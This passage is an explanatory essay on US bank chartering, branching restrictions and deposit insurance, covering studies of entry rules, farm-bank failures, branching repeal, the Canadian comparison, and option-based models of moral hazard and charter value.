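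The terms for bonds also affected how many banks opened. Massachusetts passed a free banking law in 1851, but the law accepted only bonds that sold well above face value, and nobody founded a bank under it until 1859. It is uncertain whether free banking raised the founding rate overall. Dwyer cites a 1988 study by Kenneth Ng, whose simple counts suggest that it did not, and a 1995 study by Andrew Economopoulos and Heather O'Neill, whose economic model suggests that it did.

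### The 6,000-inhabitant threshold

The national banking laws of 1863 and 1864 kept open entry and bond-backed notes. They also set a minimum capital that rose with the town's population: $50,000 for up to 6,000 inhabitants, $100,000 for up to 50,000, and $200,000 above that. Because the minimum was a fixed sum rather than a ratio, a bank that had opened could take as many deposits as people would trust it with. Some officials welcomed the barrier to entry. In 1876 the Comptroller of the Currency warned that small new banks in large cities would "so divide the business as to make them all more or less unprofitable".

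Comparing towns with many banks and towns with few is a poor way to measure the effects of competition, because prosperous towns attract both new banks and borrowers. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) avoids this problem by using the jump in required capital at 6,000 residents. The law relied on the latest census, so a town's requirement changed only when a new census was published. Existing banks did not have to raise any capital, so if they behaved differently after their town crossed the threshold, the most likely reason is that new rivals found it harder to enter.

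Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 inhabitants in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, so after the 1880 census the capital needed to found a national bank there rose from $50,000 to $100,000. The researchers used the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 to compare towns that grew past 6,000 inhabitants with towns that stayed just below. They followed about 2,400 national banks in 1,700 towns, 285 of which passed 6,000. Nearly all the towns had only one or two national banks to begin with.

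The comparison is fair if towns just above and just below the threshold were otherwise alike, and they mostly were. In slides presented in December 2020, Carlson and colleagues compared towns within 1,000 inhabitants of the threshold. On both sides, an average of 0.8 national banks had opened per town in the previous decade, and loans had grown by about 45 percent. The minimum capital requirement also mattered to founders, since about two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly that amount.

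| Over the ten years after a census | Effect of the higher minimum | Average in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.2 to 0.3 fewer | 0.2 |
| Growth of existing banks' loans | 12 to 17 percentage points lower | 27 percent |
| Existing banks' capital as a share of assets | 4 to 5 points higher | 36 percent |
| Existing banks that failed | 5 to 6 points fewer | 3 to 4 percent |

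Some effects are larger than the averages because the averages include many smaller towns. Just below the threshold, about 0.35 national banks opened per town and more than 5 percent of existing banks failed. Just above it, about 0.1 opened per town and almost none failed. State-chartered banks did not make up for the smaller number of new national banks. When the researchers repeated the entry test with false thresholds between 4,000 and 8,000 inhabitants, they found a clear effect only around 6,000.

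Existing banks responded to the threat of competition as well as to actual rivals. Their lending slowed immediately after the census, before many new banks could have opened, and it slowed just as much in towns where none opened. Carlson and colleagues infer that where new banks could open easily, existing banks lent more to leave less business for newcomers. These banks also operated with less capital. A bank sheltered from competition has larger future profits to protect (its charter value), which gives its owners a reason to be cautious.

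The result for bank failures is the most striking and the least certain. It depends on about 200 observations of banks just above the threshold, where a failure rate of 5 percent would have meant only about ten failures. New banks above the threshold also had to be larger, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of having larger ones. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024), in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"*, reanalysed the data and found mostly consistent results, though these depended partly on which towns and control variables they included.

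Safer banks came with lower farm output: ten years after a town crossed the threshold, output per person in its county was $13 to $18 lower than it would otherwise have been, against an average of about $60. That effect seems too large to come from a quarter of a bank fewer per town and slower loan growth, especially since the county figures cover much more than the town. But some reduction is plausible, because farmers needed credit.

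These banks operated without deposit insurance or a central bank, and their owners could not expect a rescue. Easier entry therefore seems to have increased risk even without a government promise to bear the losses.

### Competing charters and the boom to 1921

In 1900 Congress cut the minimum capital for a national bank to $25,000 in places with fewer than 3,000 people. Roughly two-thirds of the national banks founded in the next decade used the lower minimum. Many farm towns could now support a national bank for the first time, or a second one.

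Congress was partly catching up with the states. Some farm states let a bank open with $10,000 or less, and state banks could usually lend on land, which the law largely forbade national banks to do. Founders could choose either charter, so a strict regulator risked losing banks to a lenient one. Eugene White, in *The Regulation and Reform of the American Banking System, 1900–1929* (1983), described how this rivalry weakened rules on both sides. In 1913 Congress made another concession by letting most national banks lend on farmland.

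The number of banks more than doubled between 1900 and 1921. By 1921 there was one bank for every 3,500 Americans, and in North Dakota about one for every 720 people. Each of these small banks relied on business from a few hundred families, nearly all of whom depended on the same crops.

Charter rules made this possible, but high farm prices during the First World War gave founders a reason to open banks. In *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust*, Matthew Jaremski and David Wheelock found that rising crop prices led people to found more banks and existing banks to lend more, and that the new banks expanded especially fast. Higher minimum capital requirements dampened the response. When prices collapsed after 1920, the banks that had expanded most aggressively were more likely to close. This fits the pattern at the 6,000-inhabitant threshold, but the stakes were much higher in this period.

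### Tight entry after 1935

The bank failures of the 1920s and early 1930s persuaded many officials that the country had chartered too many banks. In 1933 Congress raised the minimum capital for national banks in small towns back to $50,000. The Banking Act of 1935 required the FDIC to consider a new bank's capital, management and likely earnings, and the "convenience and needs" of the community, before insuring it. The Comptroller had to weigh the same matters before chartering a national bank. Founders now had to convince an official that their town had room for another bank, as well as show that they had money and a clean record.

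Fewer than a hundred new banks opened each year, on average, over the next quarter of a century. Sam Peltzman, in *Entry in Commercial Banking* (1965), estimated how many would have opened under the old rules. He used the relation between foundings and conditions such as bank profits to separate the effect of the law from that of the economy. He concluded that regulation had cut entry by about half, preventing the founding of some 2,200 banks between 1936 and 1962.

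An estimate like this depends on a comparison with the years before 1935, which were far from normal. Bankers and their investors had just lived through the worst wave of bank failures in the country's history, and many may no longer have wanted to found banks, whatever the law said. Where states allowed it, existing banks could also serve a new suburb by opening a branch.

James Saxon, who became Comptroller in late 1961, thought his predecessors had protected existing banks too much, and he approved applications far more readily. The number of new national banks rose from about two dozen a year to around 200 in 1964. The economy had not changed nearly enough to explain the increase, so there must have been many people who wanted charters that earlier Comptrollers would have refused. This supports Peltzman's view that the law had been holding founders back, though it cannot confirm his estimate.

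Saxon's critics could soon point to San Francisco National Bank, which his office had chartered in 1962 and which failed in January 1965. Later that year the Comptroller stopped accepting applications for new banks in many areas. Bank failures remained rare throughout the period when new charters were tightly restricted, but deposit insurance, strict limits on what banks could do and a growing economy all helped, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the charter rules.

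### How new banks fared after 1980

The Comptroller relaxed entry rules again in 1980, giving less weight to whether a town needed another bank. About 2,800 commercial banks opened between 1980 and 1990. (Thrifts had their own chartering boom, which fed the savings and loan crisis.) More than 1,000 other commercial banks opened from 2000 to 2008. Each group went through a wave of failures while many of its banks were still young.

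| Banks chartered | Share of new banks that failed | Share of comparison banks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1990 | 16.2 percent by the end of 1994 | 7.6 percent of banks open at the end of 1979 |
| 2000 to 2008 | 12.8 percent by 2015 | 4.9 percent of small established banks |

The first row comes from the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (1997), and the second from Yan Lee and Chiwon Yom's *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (2016). In both periods, new banks failed more than twice as often as older ones.

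*Birth, Growth, and Life or Death of Newly Chartered Banks* (Robert DeYoung, 1999) followed banks founded in the early 1980s and found that they failed less often than established banks in their first few years. A new bank starts with plenty of capital and no old loans that might default. After that, its capital has to support more loans, the first loans begin to default, and its profits are still low. The failure rate rises above that of established banks and takes years to fall again. A regulator who judges an easy chartering policy by its first three years will therefore overrate it.

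Local conditions affect who takes up a charter when the law offers one. Organizational sociologists study how populations of organizations grow and shrink. They have found that when a new kind of organization is rare, each one that opens makes the kind more familiar and encourages others, until competition for customers limits growth. Freeman and Audia, in *Community Context and Founding Processes of Banking Organizations*, applied this approach to American bank offices opened between 1976 and 1988. They distinguished branches from unit banks, which have a single office. A branch relies on its parent bank's reputation, while a new unit bank depends on the reputation of its founders.

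Freeman and Audia expected personal ties to matter more in the countryside, where a well-connected founder can count on neighbours' business in good times and bad. As they predicted, the founding rate of unit banks followed the demand for banking less closely in rural areas than in cities. Branches and single-location shops showed little difference of this kind. The same ties may have helped farm towns acquire more banks than they could support in the years before 1921, although the study does not cover that period.

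### The charter drought after 2010

In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich counted more than 2,000 new banks between 1990 and 2008, over 100 a year, but only seven from 2009 to 2013. When Bank of Bird-in-Hand opened in Pennsylvania in late 2013, it was the first entirely new bank in about three years.

This had a large effect on the total. The number of insured institutions fell by 2,657 between the end of 2010 and the end of 2020. If 100 banks had opened in each of those ten years and all had survived, the fall would have been more than a third smaller.

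Many bankers blamed regulation. In 2009 the FDIC responded to losses on recently founded banks by extending the period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven. During that time a bank had to hold capital of at least 8 percent of its assets and get approval for major changes to its business plan. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more rules. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small banks, which have fewer loans to spread them over.

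The other explanation is that founding a bank had stopped being profitable. A bank earns much of its income by paying depositors less than the market rate of interest. If the market rate is 5 percent and depositors accept 1 percent, each $100 of deposits brings in $4 a year before costs, compared with at most 25 cents if the market rate is 0.25 percent. Rates stayed near zero from the end of 2008 until late 2015, and few businesses wanted to borrow in the years just after the crisis.

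Adams and Gramlich estimated how bank foundings had responded to economic conditions in earlier decades, then used those estimates to predict how many banks would have opened after the crisis if regulation had not changed. They concluded that low interest rates and the weak economy alone would have caused at least 75 percent of the decline in new banks.

Later events make it harder to believe that low interest rates fully explain the shortage of new banks. The FDIC went back to a three-year period in 2016, and a few more banks opened, but never at the old pace. Short-term interest rates were above 5 percent for much of 2023 and 2024, yet only about half a dozen banks opened in each year. If low rates had been the main obstacle, many more should have opened once rates rose. The remaining rules may be part of the reason. Technology also costs more than it did in the 1990s, and there are alternatives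 to founding a bank. An investor who wants a charter can buy a small bank, and a financial technology company can offer accounts through a partner bank without a charter.

Interest in charters revived in 2025, when new leaders at the federal agencies encouraged applications. The OCC received 14 applications for new banks that year, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. In October it gave preliminary approval to Erebor Bank, which technology investors had set up to serve technology companies. In December it conditionally approved five national trust banks, including ones for the digital-currency companies Circle and Ripple. Such banks hold assets for customers but do not take insured deposits. The FDIC approved insurance for banks owned by Ford and General Motors in January 2026, and in August it introduced its 120-day contingent approval for new banks.

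Few of these applicants resemble the local banks that made up most earlier booms, and an approved bank may never open. Apparently no new bank opened in the third quarter of 2025, since mergers and sales accounted for the entire fall in the number of insured institutions.

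## Branching bans and what followed their repeal

A bank's charter also determined where it could do business, and in much of the country that meant a single building. As late as 1975, only fourteen states allowed banks to open branches statewide, and twelve banned branches altogether, according to *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997). No state let an out-of-state banking company buy one of its banks. Nearly all of these limits were gone less than twenty years later.

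### Who wanted one-office banks

Legislators first limited branches in the nineteenth century, partly to prevent wildcat banking. Many Americans also feared the political power of large banks. In 1939 the secretary of the Independent Bankers Association, which represented small banks, warned Congress that branching would bring in a foreign system, "monopolistic, undemocratic and with tinges of fascism".

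Federal law mostly followed the states. The national banking laws of the 1860s did not explicitly forbid branches, but successive Comptrollers interpreted them as doing so. In 1927 the McFadden Act let national banks open branches, but only in their home city and only if state law allowed it.

Unit bankers had an interest in keeping out branches of larger banks. Marquis and Lounsbury's *Vive la Résistance* cites a mid-1930s survey in which 90 percent of Nebraska's unit bank executives opposed branching. But bankers alone could not have won the 1924 referendum in which Illinois voters rejected branch banking.

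Calomiris and Ramírez (2004), in *The Political Economy of Bank Entry Restrictions*, argue that many borrowers gained from branching bans too. A farmer's wealth is mostly land, which can't be moved. If local land prices fall, a bank with branches can move its lending to another region, but a unit bank has to keep lending locally or hold bonds. A farmer who borrows from a unit bank therefore has a better chance of getting credit in a bad year, and pays for it through higher interest in other years. They call this implicit credit insurance.

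The evidence comes from differences between states in the 1920s. Branching bans were more common where farm wealth per farm resident was high and where more households had mortgages, and less common where manufacturers had more capital. States with strict branching laws were also less likely to suspend farm foreclosures in the early 1930s, perhaps because their farmers needed that protection less.

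The insurance was expensive. National banks' profit margins were 33 to 50 percent higher in states that restricted branching. Banks there charged borrowers 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more, but paid depositors only about 0.3 points less. Calomiris and Ramírez reason that a monopolist would have worsened rates about equally for both groups, so they attribute most of the extra profit to the greater risk of lending in one place. This assumes depositors and borrowers could switch banks equally easily. But a saver could mail money to a distant bank much more easily than a farmer could borrow from one, so local monopoly may explain more of the extra profit than they allow.

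Branching bans probably limited competition most in remote places. Calomiris and Ramírez compared counties in Virginia, which allowed branches, with counties in West Virginia, which banned them. Branching was associated with more bank offices only in the least populated quarter of counties, those with 11,500 people or fewer.

### Pooling the risks of ten towns

Suppose ten towns each have a unit bank like the small one described earlier, with assets of 100 and capital of 5. Each town has a 1-in-20 chance every year of a disaster, such as a ruined harvest, that costs its bank 15. That is more than the bank's capital, so each bank has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year.

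Now merge the ten into one bank with ten offices, assets of 1,000 and capital of 50. Disasters in three towns would cost it 45, which it could survive, so it fails only if four or more towns have a disaster in the same year. If the towns' fortunes are unlinked, the chance of that is

1 − (0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075 + 0.010) ≈ 0.001

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three disasters. The merged bank fails about once in a thousand years, although its average yearly loss is 7.5, exactly what the ten separate banks would lose between them.

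Pooling helps much less if all ten towns grow wheat. Suppose the wheat price has a 4 percent chance of collapsing each year, a collapse hits every town at once, and local trouble brings each town's total risk to the same 5 percent. The merged bank now fails in about 4 percent of years.

| Source of the towns' disasters | Yearly chance that a given unit bank fails | Yearly chance that the ten-office bank fails |
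|---|---|---|
| Separate local causes | 5% | 0.1% |
| Mostly the price of one crop | 5% | 4% |
| Only the price of one crop | 5% | 5% |

In the last two cases, a failure of the merged bank also closes the bank office in all ten towns together.

Even when disasters in different towns are unlinked, a merger can make failure more likely if the owners respond by cutting capital. If the merged bank has capital of 25 instead of 50, disasters in two towns are enough to ruin it. The chance of that is 8.6 percent a year, which is higher than a unit bank's chance of failure.

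### The farm-bank failures of 1921 to 1929

Events after the First World War showed how similar the risks facing farm banks were. The war cut European harvests, and the average price of eleven American crops rose by 160 percent between 1914 and 1919, according to *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust*. Farmers used their higher incomes and a great deal of borrowed money to buy more land. The average value of an acre of farmland rose by 51 percent between 1910 and 1920, and farm mortgage debt rose by 83 percent.

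Private individuals held most of these mortgages. Commercial banks held only 14 percent in 1920, but they also lent to farmers for equipment and other needs. In the eighteen farm states that Jaremski and Wheelock studied, banks founded during the war supplied about a third of the growth in bank lending between 1914 and 1920. About three-fifths of the new banks opened in towns that had no bank in 1910.

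Most lenders and farmers expected prices to stay high, but European farms recovered quickly. By 1921 crop prices were about half their 1919 level, and by 1925 farmland had lost an average of 27 percent of its value. Bank mortgages on farms typically ran for less than three years, and much of the debt was due at the end. Many farmers who had bought land at peak prices therefore had to repay or refinance when it was worth less than they had paid and their crops sold for about half as much.

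The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Bank Suspensions, 1921-1936* (1937) lists 5,712 suspensions between 1921 and 1929. The worst year was 1926, with 976 suspensions, long after crop prices fell, which fits the slow decline of most failing banks. The suspended banks held $1.62 billion in deposits, an average of only about $284,000 each. Nearly four-fifths of the banks were in places with fewer than 2,500 people, and 39 percent were in places with fewer than 500.

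| Bank's loans and investments | Suspensions in 1921–1929 per 100 banks of that size open in June 1920 |
|---|---|
| Under $150,000 | 35 |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 11 |
| $2 million to $5 million | 5 |
| $50 million or more | 0 |

Suspension rates varied just as much across the country. New England and the Middle Atlantic states had 1.4 suspensions per 100 banks over the nine years, while South Dakota had 70. South Dakota was also one of eight states that insured deposits, which encouraged some banks to take more risk. The smallest banks were mostly in the farm regions, so the table cannot separate the risk of being small from the risk of depending on wheat or cotton.

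Bank failures also made further failures more likely. Jaremski and Wheelock found that land prices fell further in counties where more banks closed. That reduced the value of the collateral behind the surviving banks' loans. A unit bank had only one office, so it could not offset losses on those loans with profits from offices in other counties.

### Did branching protect banks?

White (1984), in *A Reinterpretation of the Banking Crisis of 1930*, blamed restrictions on branching for leaving the country with thousands of small banks that had put most of their money into similar loans. David Wheelock (1995) found that states that allowed branching had lower bank failure rates in the Depression than states that did not.

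Virginia and West Virginia provide a rough check. The Federal Reserve Bulletin gives these rates, which leave out private banks and mutual savings banks:

| | Suspensions per 100 banks, 1921–1929 | Suspensions per 100 banks, 1930–1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (branches allowed) | 8.7 | 26.6 |
| West Virginia (branches banned) | 10.1 | 49.0 |

The gap between the two states was small in the 1920s and large in the Depression. Branching may have helped, but West Virginia also depended heavily on coal, and two states are too few to separate the effect of branching laws from that of coal.

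Comparisons of state laws have another weakness, which is that hardly any farm towns had a branch, even in states that allowed branching. *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust* covers eighteen farm states, some of which allowed it. In 1920, banks in these states had only 174 branches outside their home cities, and most of these belonged to banks in the largest cities. We can therefore learn little from the failures of the 1920s about how a real branch network would have coped.

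In a 2000 study of individual banks, Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that banks with branches were more likely than unit banks to fail in the Depression. One reason was that branch banks kept smaller reserves, much as the merged bank in the example runs with half the capital. States with branching can still have fewer failures. If competition from branches drives weak unit banks out of business in good years, fewer weak banks remain when a crisis comes, even if branch banks are no safer.

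### The Canadian comparison

Canada allowed banks to open branches nationwide, and by the late 1920s about ten banks ran thousands of them. Only twelve Canadian banks failed between 1890 and 1966, and none after the Home Bank in 1923. Canada had no formal deposit insurance until 1967, and the Depression hurt its economy about as badly as the American one. Wheat farmers in Saskatchewan depended on the same world market as those in North Dakota, which had more than 60 suspensions per 100 banks in the 1920s, but the Canadian banks that lent to wheat farmers also lent in Toronto and Montreal.

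Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff attribute Canada's stability to the size and diversification of its banks, according to NBER's *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (2011). But Canadian banks differed from American ones in more than branching. They had few rivals, which gave them valuable charters to protect, and from 1914 they could borrow from the government against their assets.

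The strongest objection comes from Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts, who argued in 1993 that the Canadian government had implicitly guaranteed all bank deposits since 1923. On their account, officials arranged mergers for weak banks before they could fail, and the public came to believe that no bank would be allowed to close. When a Federal Reserve committee described the safety record of Canada's branch banks, it discussed "forced amalgamations" alongside failures. If weak banks disappeared in mergers, counting only failures makes the system look sounder than it was.

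Other economists doubt that Canadian depositors had any such guarantee. Six of the twelve bank failures after 1890 left depositors with losses. But all twelve happened by 1923, when Kryzanowski and Roberts say the guarantee began, so these losses do not disprove their claim. Since no bank failed afterwards, nobody could see whether the government would have paid.

A surviving branch bank may also close its office in a struggling town. Depositors then keep their money, which they might not if a unit bank failed, but local borrowers may still lose their credit. Many American landowners had supported unit banking for that reason. Canada's record is good evidence that nationwide branching can protect depositors, but it cannot show how much of that protection came from branching alone.

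### The repeal, state by state

States have usually relaxed their branching laws when banks were in trouble. Calomiris and Ramírez count fifteen states that did so between 1920 and 1939, only four in the next forty years, and fifteen more in the 1980s. A failed bank is easier to sell if a bank from another town is allowed to buy it and keep it open as a branch.

New technology had also weakened the opposition to branching. Cash machines and money market funds, which invest savers' money in short-term debt, gave customers alternatives to the local bank, so branching bans protected local banks' owners less than before. Better information about distant borrowers made it easier for large banks to lend outside their home area. In the mid-1980s the Comptroller let national banks branch freely in states where thrifts could already do so, which opened several southern states to branching.

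Interstate banking took longer to start. A 1956 federal law let a bank holding company (a company that owns banks) buy a bank in another state only if that state agreed. No state agreed until Maine in 1978, and Maine admitted only companies from states that would admit its own. No other state followed until 1982, when New York, Massachusetts and Alaska began admitting outside companies. By the end of 1992, every state except Hawaii admitted outside holding companies, and all but three states allowed statewide branching. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which took full effect in 1997, removed most of the remaining barriers. It let banks run branches across state lines unless a state opted out, as Texas and Montana did.

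### What changed after repeal

States lifted their branching limits at different times, which gave economists something close to an experiment. They could use states that kept their limits to estimate what might have happened in Pennsylvania if it had not lifted its own in 1982. Pennsylvania's loan losses rose by about 0.3 percentage points after the change, while losses rose by 0.7 points in states that had not changed their laws. Pennsylvania therefore did 0.4 points better than the comparison, although its losses alone would suggest that the policy had failed.

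Jayaratne and Strahan applied this reasoning to the years from 1978 to 1992. They modelled a state's loan losses in a given year as

national effect of that year + lasting difference of that state + γ₁ (if it allows branching) + γ₂ (if it allows interstate banking) + chance

The first term removes the effects of national booms and recessions, and the second removes permanent differences between states, such as Texas's dependence on oil. γ₁ is then the average change when a state allowed branching. The sample excludes Delaware and South Dakota, where credit card companies had distorted the figures. The results give an estimate of what the typical state would have looked like under each set of rules.

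| Average for 1978–1992 | Branching and interstate banking restricted | Statewide branching allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans written off in a year, share of all loans | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Running costs, share of assets | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Interest earned on loans | 11.5% | 11.1% |

At the loss rates in the first row, the small bank with 75 in loans loses 0.45 a year instead of 0.90, a large difference when its capital is only 5. Borrowers got most of the benefit through lower interest rates, while depositors' rates did not change. Losses fell relative to the comparison states in 31 of the 33 states that Jayaratne and Strahan could check. Interstate banking seemed to reduce losses further, to 0.4 percent, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for each state's economic cycle.

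The improvement seems to have come mainly from good banks taking business from bad ones. Jayaratne and Strahan ranked each state's banks by profitability and followed the top group, which started with about half of the state's bank assets. That group's share grew by 1.8 percentage points in the six years before repeal and by 8.5 points in the six-year period around and after it. The branching limits had kept well-run banks small and protected badly run ones from competition.

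State economies also grew faster after repeal, with income per person rising by an extra 0.51 percentage points a year, compared with average growth of 1.6 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.97, and the effect faded after about ten years. *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1996) concluded that banks had made better loans rather than more of them.

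The main reason for doubt is timing. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana all allowed branching in 1988, soon after a collapse in the oil price had filled their banks with bad loans. Losses there would have fallen from such a high level with or without branching. Jayaratne and Strahan controlled for growth in each state's income, which made the effect smaller but did not remove it. Boustanifar (2014) found that earlier growth in wages and employment did not help predict when a state would allow branching. Neither check fully rules out that bank losses prompted the repeal, as the history of branching laws would suggest. The improvement was so widespread that this can hardly explain all of it, but repeal may well have reduced loan losses by less than half.

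Banks that cross state lines can also steady a local economy. *The Real Effects of U.S. Banking Deregulation* (Strahan, 2002) reports that after interstate banking began, a state's economy suffered less when its own banks lost capital. This is the advantage of the ten-office bank on a larger scale, because the head office can send money to a state where local banks cannot lend.

### Mergers and the new banks that followed

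Repeal changed how banks disappeared, with acquisitions far outnumbering failures. Hundreds of banks and thrifts failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but fewer than 70 insured institutions failed nationwide from 1994 to 2002. Over the same period, Marquis and Lounsbury counted 1,939 acquisitions of smaller local banks in 379 metropolitan areas. Their count excludes the many separate banks that holding companies already owned and could now turn into branches.

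In the typical state, out-of-state companies held 2 percent of deposits in 1979 and 28 percent in 1994. Opponents of repeal had warned that consolidation would let large banks overcharge their customers. At first this did not seem to happen, because most buyers came from other towns, so the number of competitors in each town changed little. But the largest banks became far bigger, and governments have been more willing to rescue large banks than small ones.

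People also kept founding banks. In the same metropolitan areas, 1,136 opened between 1994 and 2002, about 59 for every 100 acquisitions. Marquis and Lounsbury separately compared the 1,195 acquisitions by out-of-town banks and the 744 by local ones with the number of banks that opened within the next two years or so. After adjusting for population growth, income, savings and the number of banks already in the area, they found that each additional out-of-town acquisition was associated with about 9 percent more foundings, and each additional local one with about 5 percent more.

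The link between outside acquisitions and new banks was stronger where local banks employed more people. Marquis and Lounsbury see this as resistance by bankers who disliked working for a distant head office and left to start community banks, taking like-minded customers with them. Their explanation is plausible, and the trade press of the time described many such founders. But the study counted new banks without tracing who started them. Large banks also tend to lend less to small businesses, so a founder who didn't care about local control could have seen a chance to profit. Either motive would produce more new banks after an outside takeover, and many founders probably had both.

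These foundings slowed the fall in the number of banks, but they also replaced some established local banks with new and riskier ones.

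## Why a guarantee rewards risk

Charter and branching rules affected which banks existed and how much competition they faced. Deposit insurance adds moral hazard, and economists can calculate how much a bank's owners stand to gain from it.

### Insurance as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. Someone who owns a share worth $100 and a put with a price of $95 can lose no more than $5 on the share. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) showed that deposit insurance works in the same way. If a bank's assets are worth more than its deposits, the owners pay the depositors and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the owners hand them to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full. In effect, the owners have sold the assets to the insurer for the amount owed to depositors.

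Owners of an uninsured bank can also walk away from its debts, but depositors who understand this will demand higher interest. Insured depositors accept the interest rate on a safe investment, so unless the insurer charges for the risk, the owners pay nothing for the option to walk away.

Merton could calculate what the option was worth with a formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973 for options on shares. The value of the guarantee, G, is

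G = D × N(−d₂) − A × N(−d₁)

where

d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The symbols mean:

- A is the market value of the bank's assets today.
- D is the present value of its insured deposits, which is the sum that would grow to the promised amount if invested safely.
- σ is the volatility of the assets, the standard deviation of their yearly return. At 5 percent, the return falls within about 5 percentage points of its average in two years out of three.
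- T is the number of years until the insurer next checks the bank and closes it if it is insolvent.
- N(x) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The first term is the value today of what the insurer would pay depositors if the bank failed, and the second is the value of the assets the insurer would take over. The formula treats the assets' value as moving randomly, with constant volatility and no sudden jumps.

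Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits with a present value of 95, and the insurer checks it in a year. If the assets' volatility is 5 percent, d₁ is 1.05 and d₂ is 1.00, and the guarantee is worth 95 × 0.1584 − 100 × 0.1467, or about 0.4. If volatility is 15 percent, the guarantee is worth about 3.7.

| Volatility of assets | Value of guarantee, deposits of 95 | Value of guarantee, deposits of 90 |
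|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The owners' stake is worth their capital plus the value of the guarantee. If the owners of the bank with deposits of 95 raise the volatility of its assets from 5 to 15 percent, their stake rises from 5.4 to 8.7, although the assets are still worth 100. The extra 3.3 comes from the insurer. To discourage them, the premium would have to rise with the risk, because they would pay a flat premium of 0.4 either way.

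These numbers exaggerate what insurance is worth to most banks. Even at 5 percent volatility, the formula gives the bank with deposits of 95 about a one-in-six chance of ending the year insolvent, but the actual failure rate has averaged about 0.3 percent a year since 1959. Most banks must therefore have steadier assets or more capital than this example. The guarantee is worth a great deal to a weak bank and almost nothing to a strong one. *On the Valuation of Deposit Institutions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, therefore describes an underpriced guarantee as capital contributed by the government, and argues that regulators should not count it as the bank's own.

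Insurance can also increase losses without any banker choosing more risk. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Deposit Insurance*, point out that insured depositors do not need to tell good bankers from bad ones, so incompetent bankers who would otherwise have struggled to attract deposits can stay in business. If failures rise after a government introduces insurance, the cause could be greater risk-taking or incompetence.

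### Gambling for resurrection

The incentive to take risks is strongest when the owners have already lost their capital. Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and deposits of 100. If regulators close it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 10. If it stays open, it can take a gamble with a 25 percent chance of raising its assets to 120 and a 75 percent chance of reducing them to 70. The owners get 20 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, in which case the insurer loses 30.

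| | Close today | Gamble succeeds (25%) | Gamble fails (75%) | Average result of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 90 | 120 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Insurer loses | 10 | 0 | 30 | 22.5 |

The gamble reduces the expected value of the assets by 7.5, but the owners still prefer it because they expect to receive 5 instead of nothing. The insurer's expected loss rises by 12.5, of which 5 goes to the owners and 7.5 is wasted. Economists call such bets "gambling for resurrection".

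If the gamble fails and the regulator leaves the bank open, the owners have reason to take a bigger risk. With assets of 70 against deposits of 100, only a bet that can return more than 43 percent could leave the owners anything. The insurer would do best to close the bank while its assets are still worth 90, but the bank's accounts may not yet show the loss. Regulators can also choose forbearance, knowingly letting an insolvent or undercapitalised bank stay open, as they did with many thrifts in the 1980s.

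Shareholders seem to have noticed the value of such bets. Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, describe a 1994 study of savings and loan associations by Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean. Among associations with little capital, those that held more junk bonds (high-interest debt of risky companies) had higher stock returns.

Gambling of this kind probably does not explain most bank failures, however. Failing banks typically grew fast before they shrank, so many must have made the loans that ruined them while their owners still had capital to lose. A shrinking bank can still replace safe loans with risky ones, though.

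### Charter value

The option model leaves out charter value, the future profits that owners lose when their bank closes. Charter value is highest at banks with loyal depositors and few competitors.

A solvent bank with assets of 105 and deposits of 100 illustrates how this changes the decision. As before, a gamble has a 25 percent chance of adding 30 to its assets and a 75 percent chance of reducing them by 20.

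| | Owners' expected wealth if the bank plays safe | Owners' expected wealth if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| No charter value | 5 | 8.75 |
| Charter value of 10 | 15 | 11.25 |

The owners should gamble if the bank's charter has no value, but not if it is worth 10, because the gamble has a 75 percent chance of closing the bank. They prefer safety to this gamble whenever their capital and charter value total more than 10. Charter value therefore discourages risk much as capital does, although depositors and the insurer cannot collect it when the bank fails.

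Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, showed that a bank's best policy could be either extreme caution or extreme risk, depending on the value of its charter. Owners lose the charter if the bank fails, so the less it is worth, the more likely they are to choose risk. Marcus warned that deregulation was making banks easier to found and reducing the value of existing charters, and that more banks might become insolvent unless the government acted to offset this.

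Limits on new bank charters after 1935 protected the value of existing charters by keeping out competitors. Congress also limited how hard existing banks could compete for deposits.

### Ceilings on deposit interest

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. It also required the Federal Reserve to cap rates on savings and fixed-term deposits, which it did under Regulation Q. Many officials blamed the bank failures of the Depression on competition for deposits. Joseph Broderick, New York's superintendent of banks, argued that banks had bought unsuitable securities to earn enough to match the interest others were paying, according to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025).

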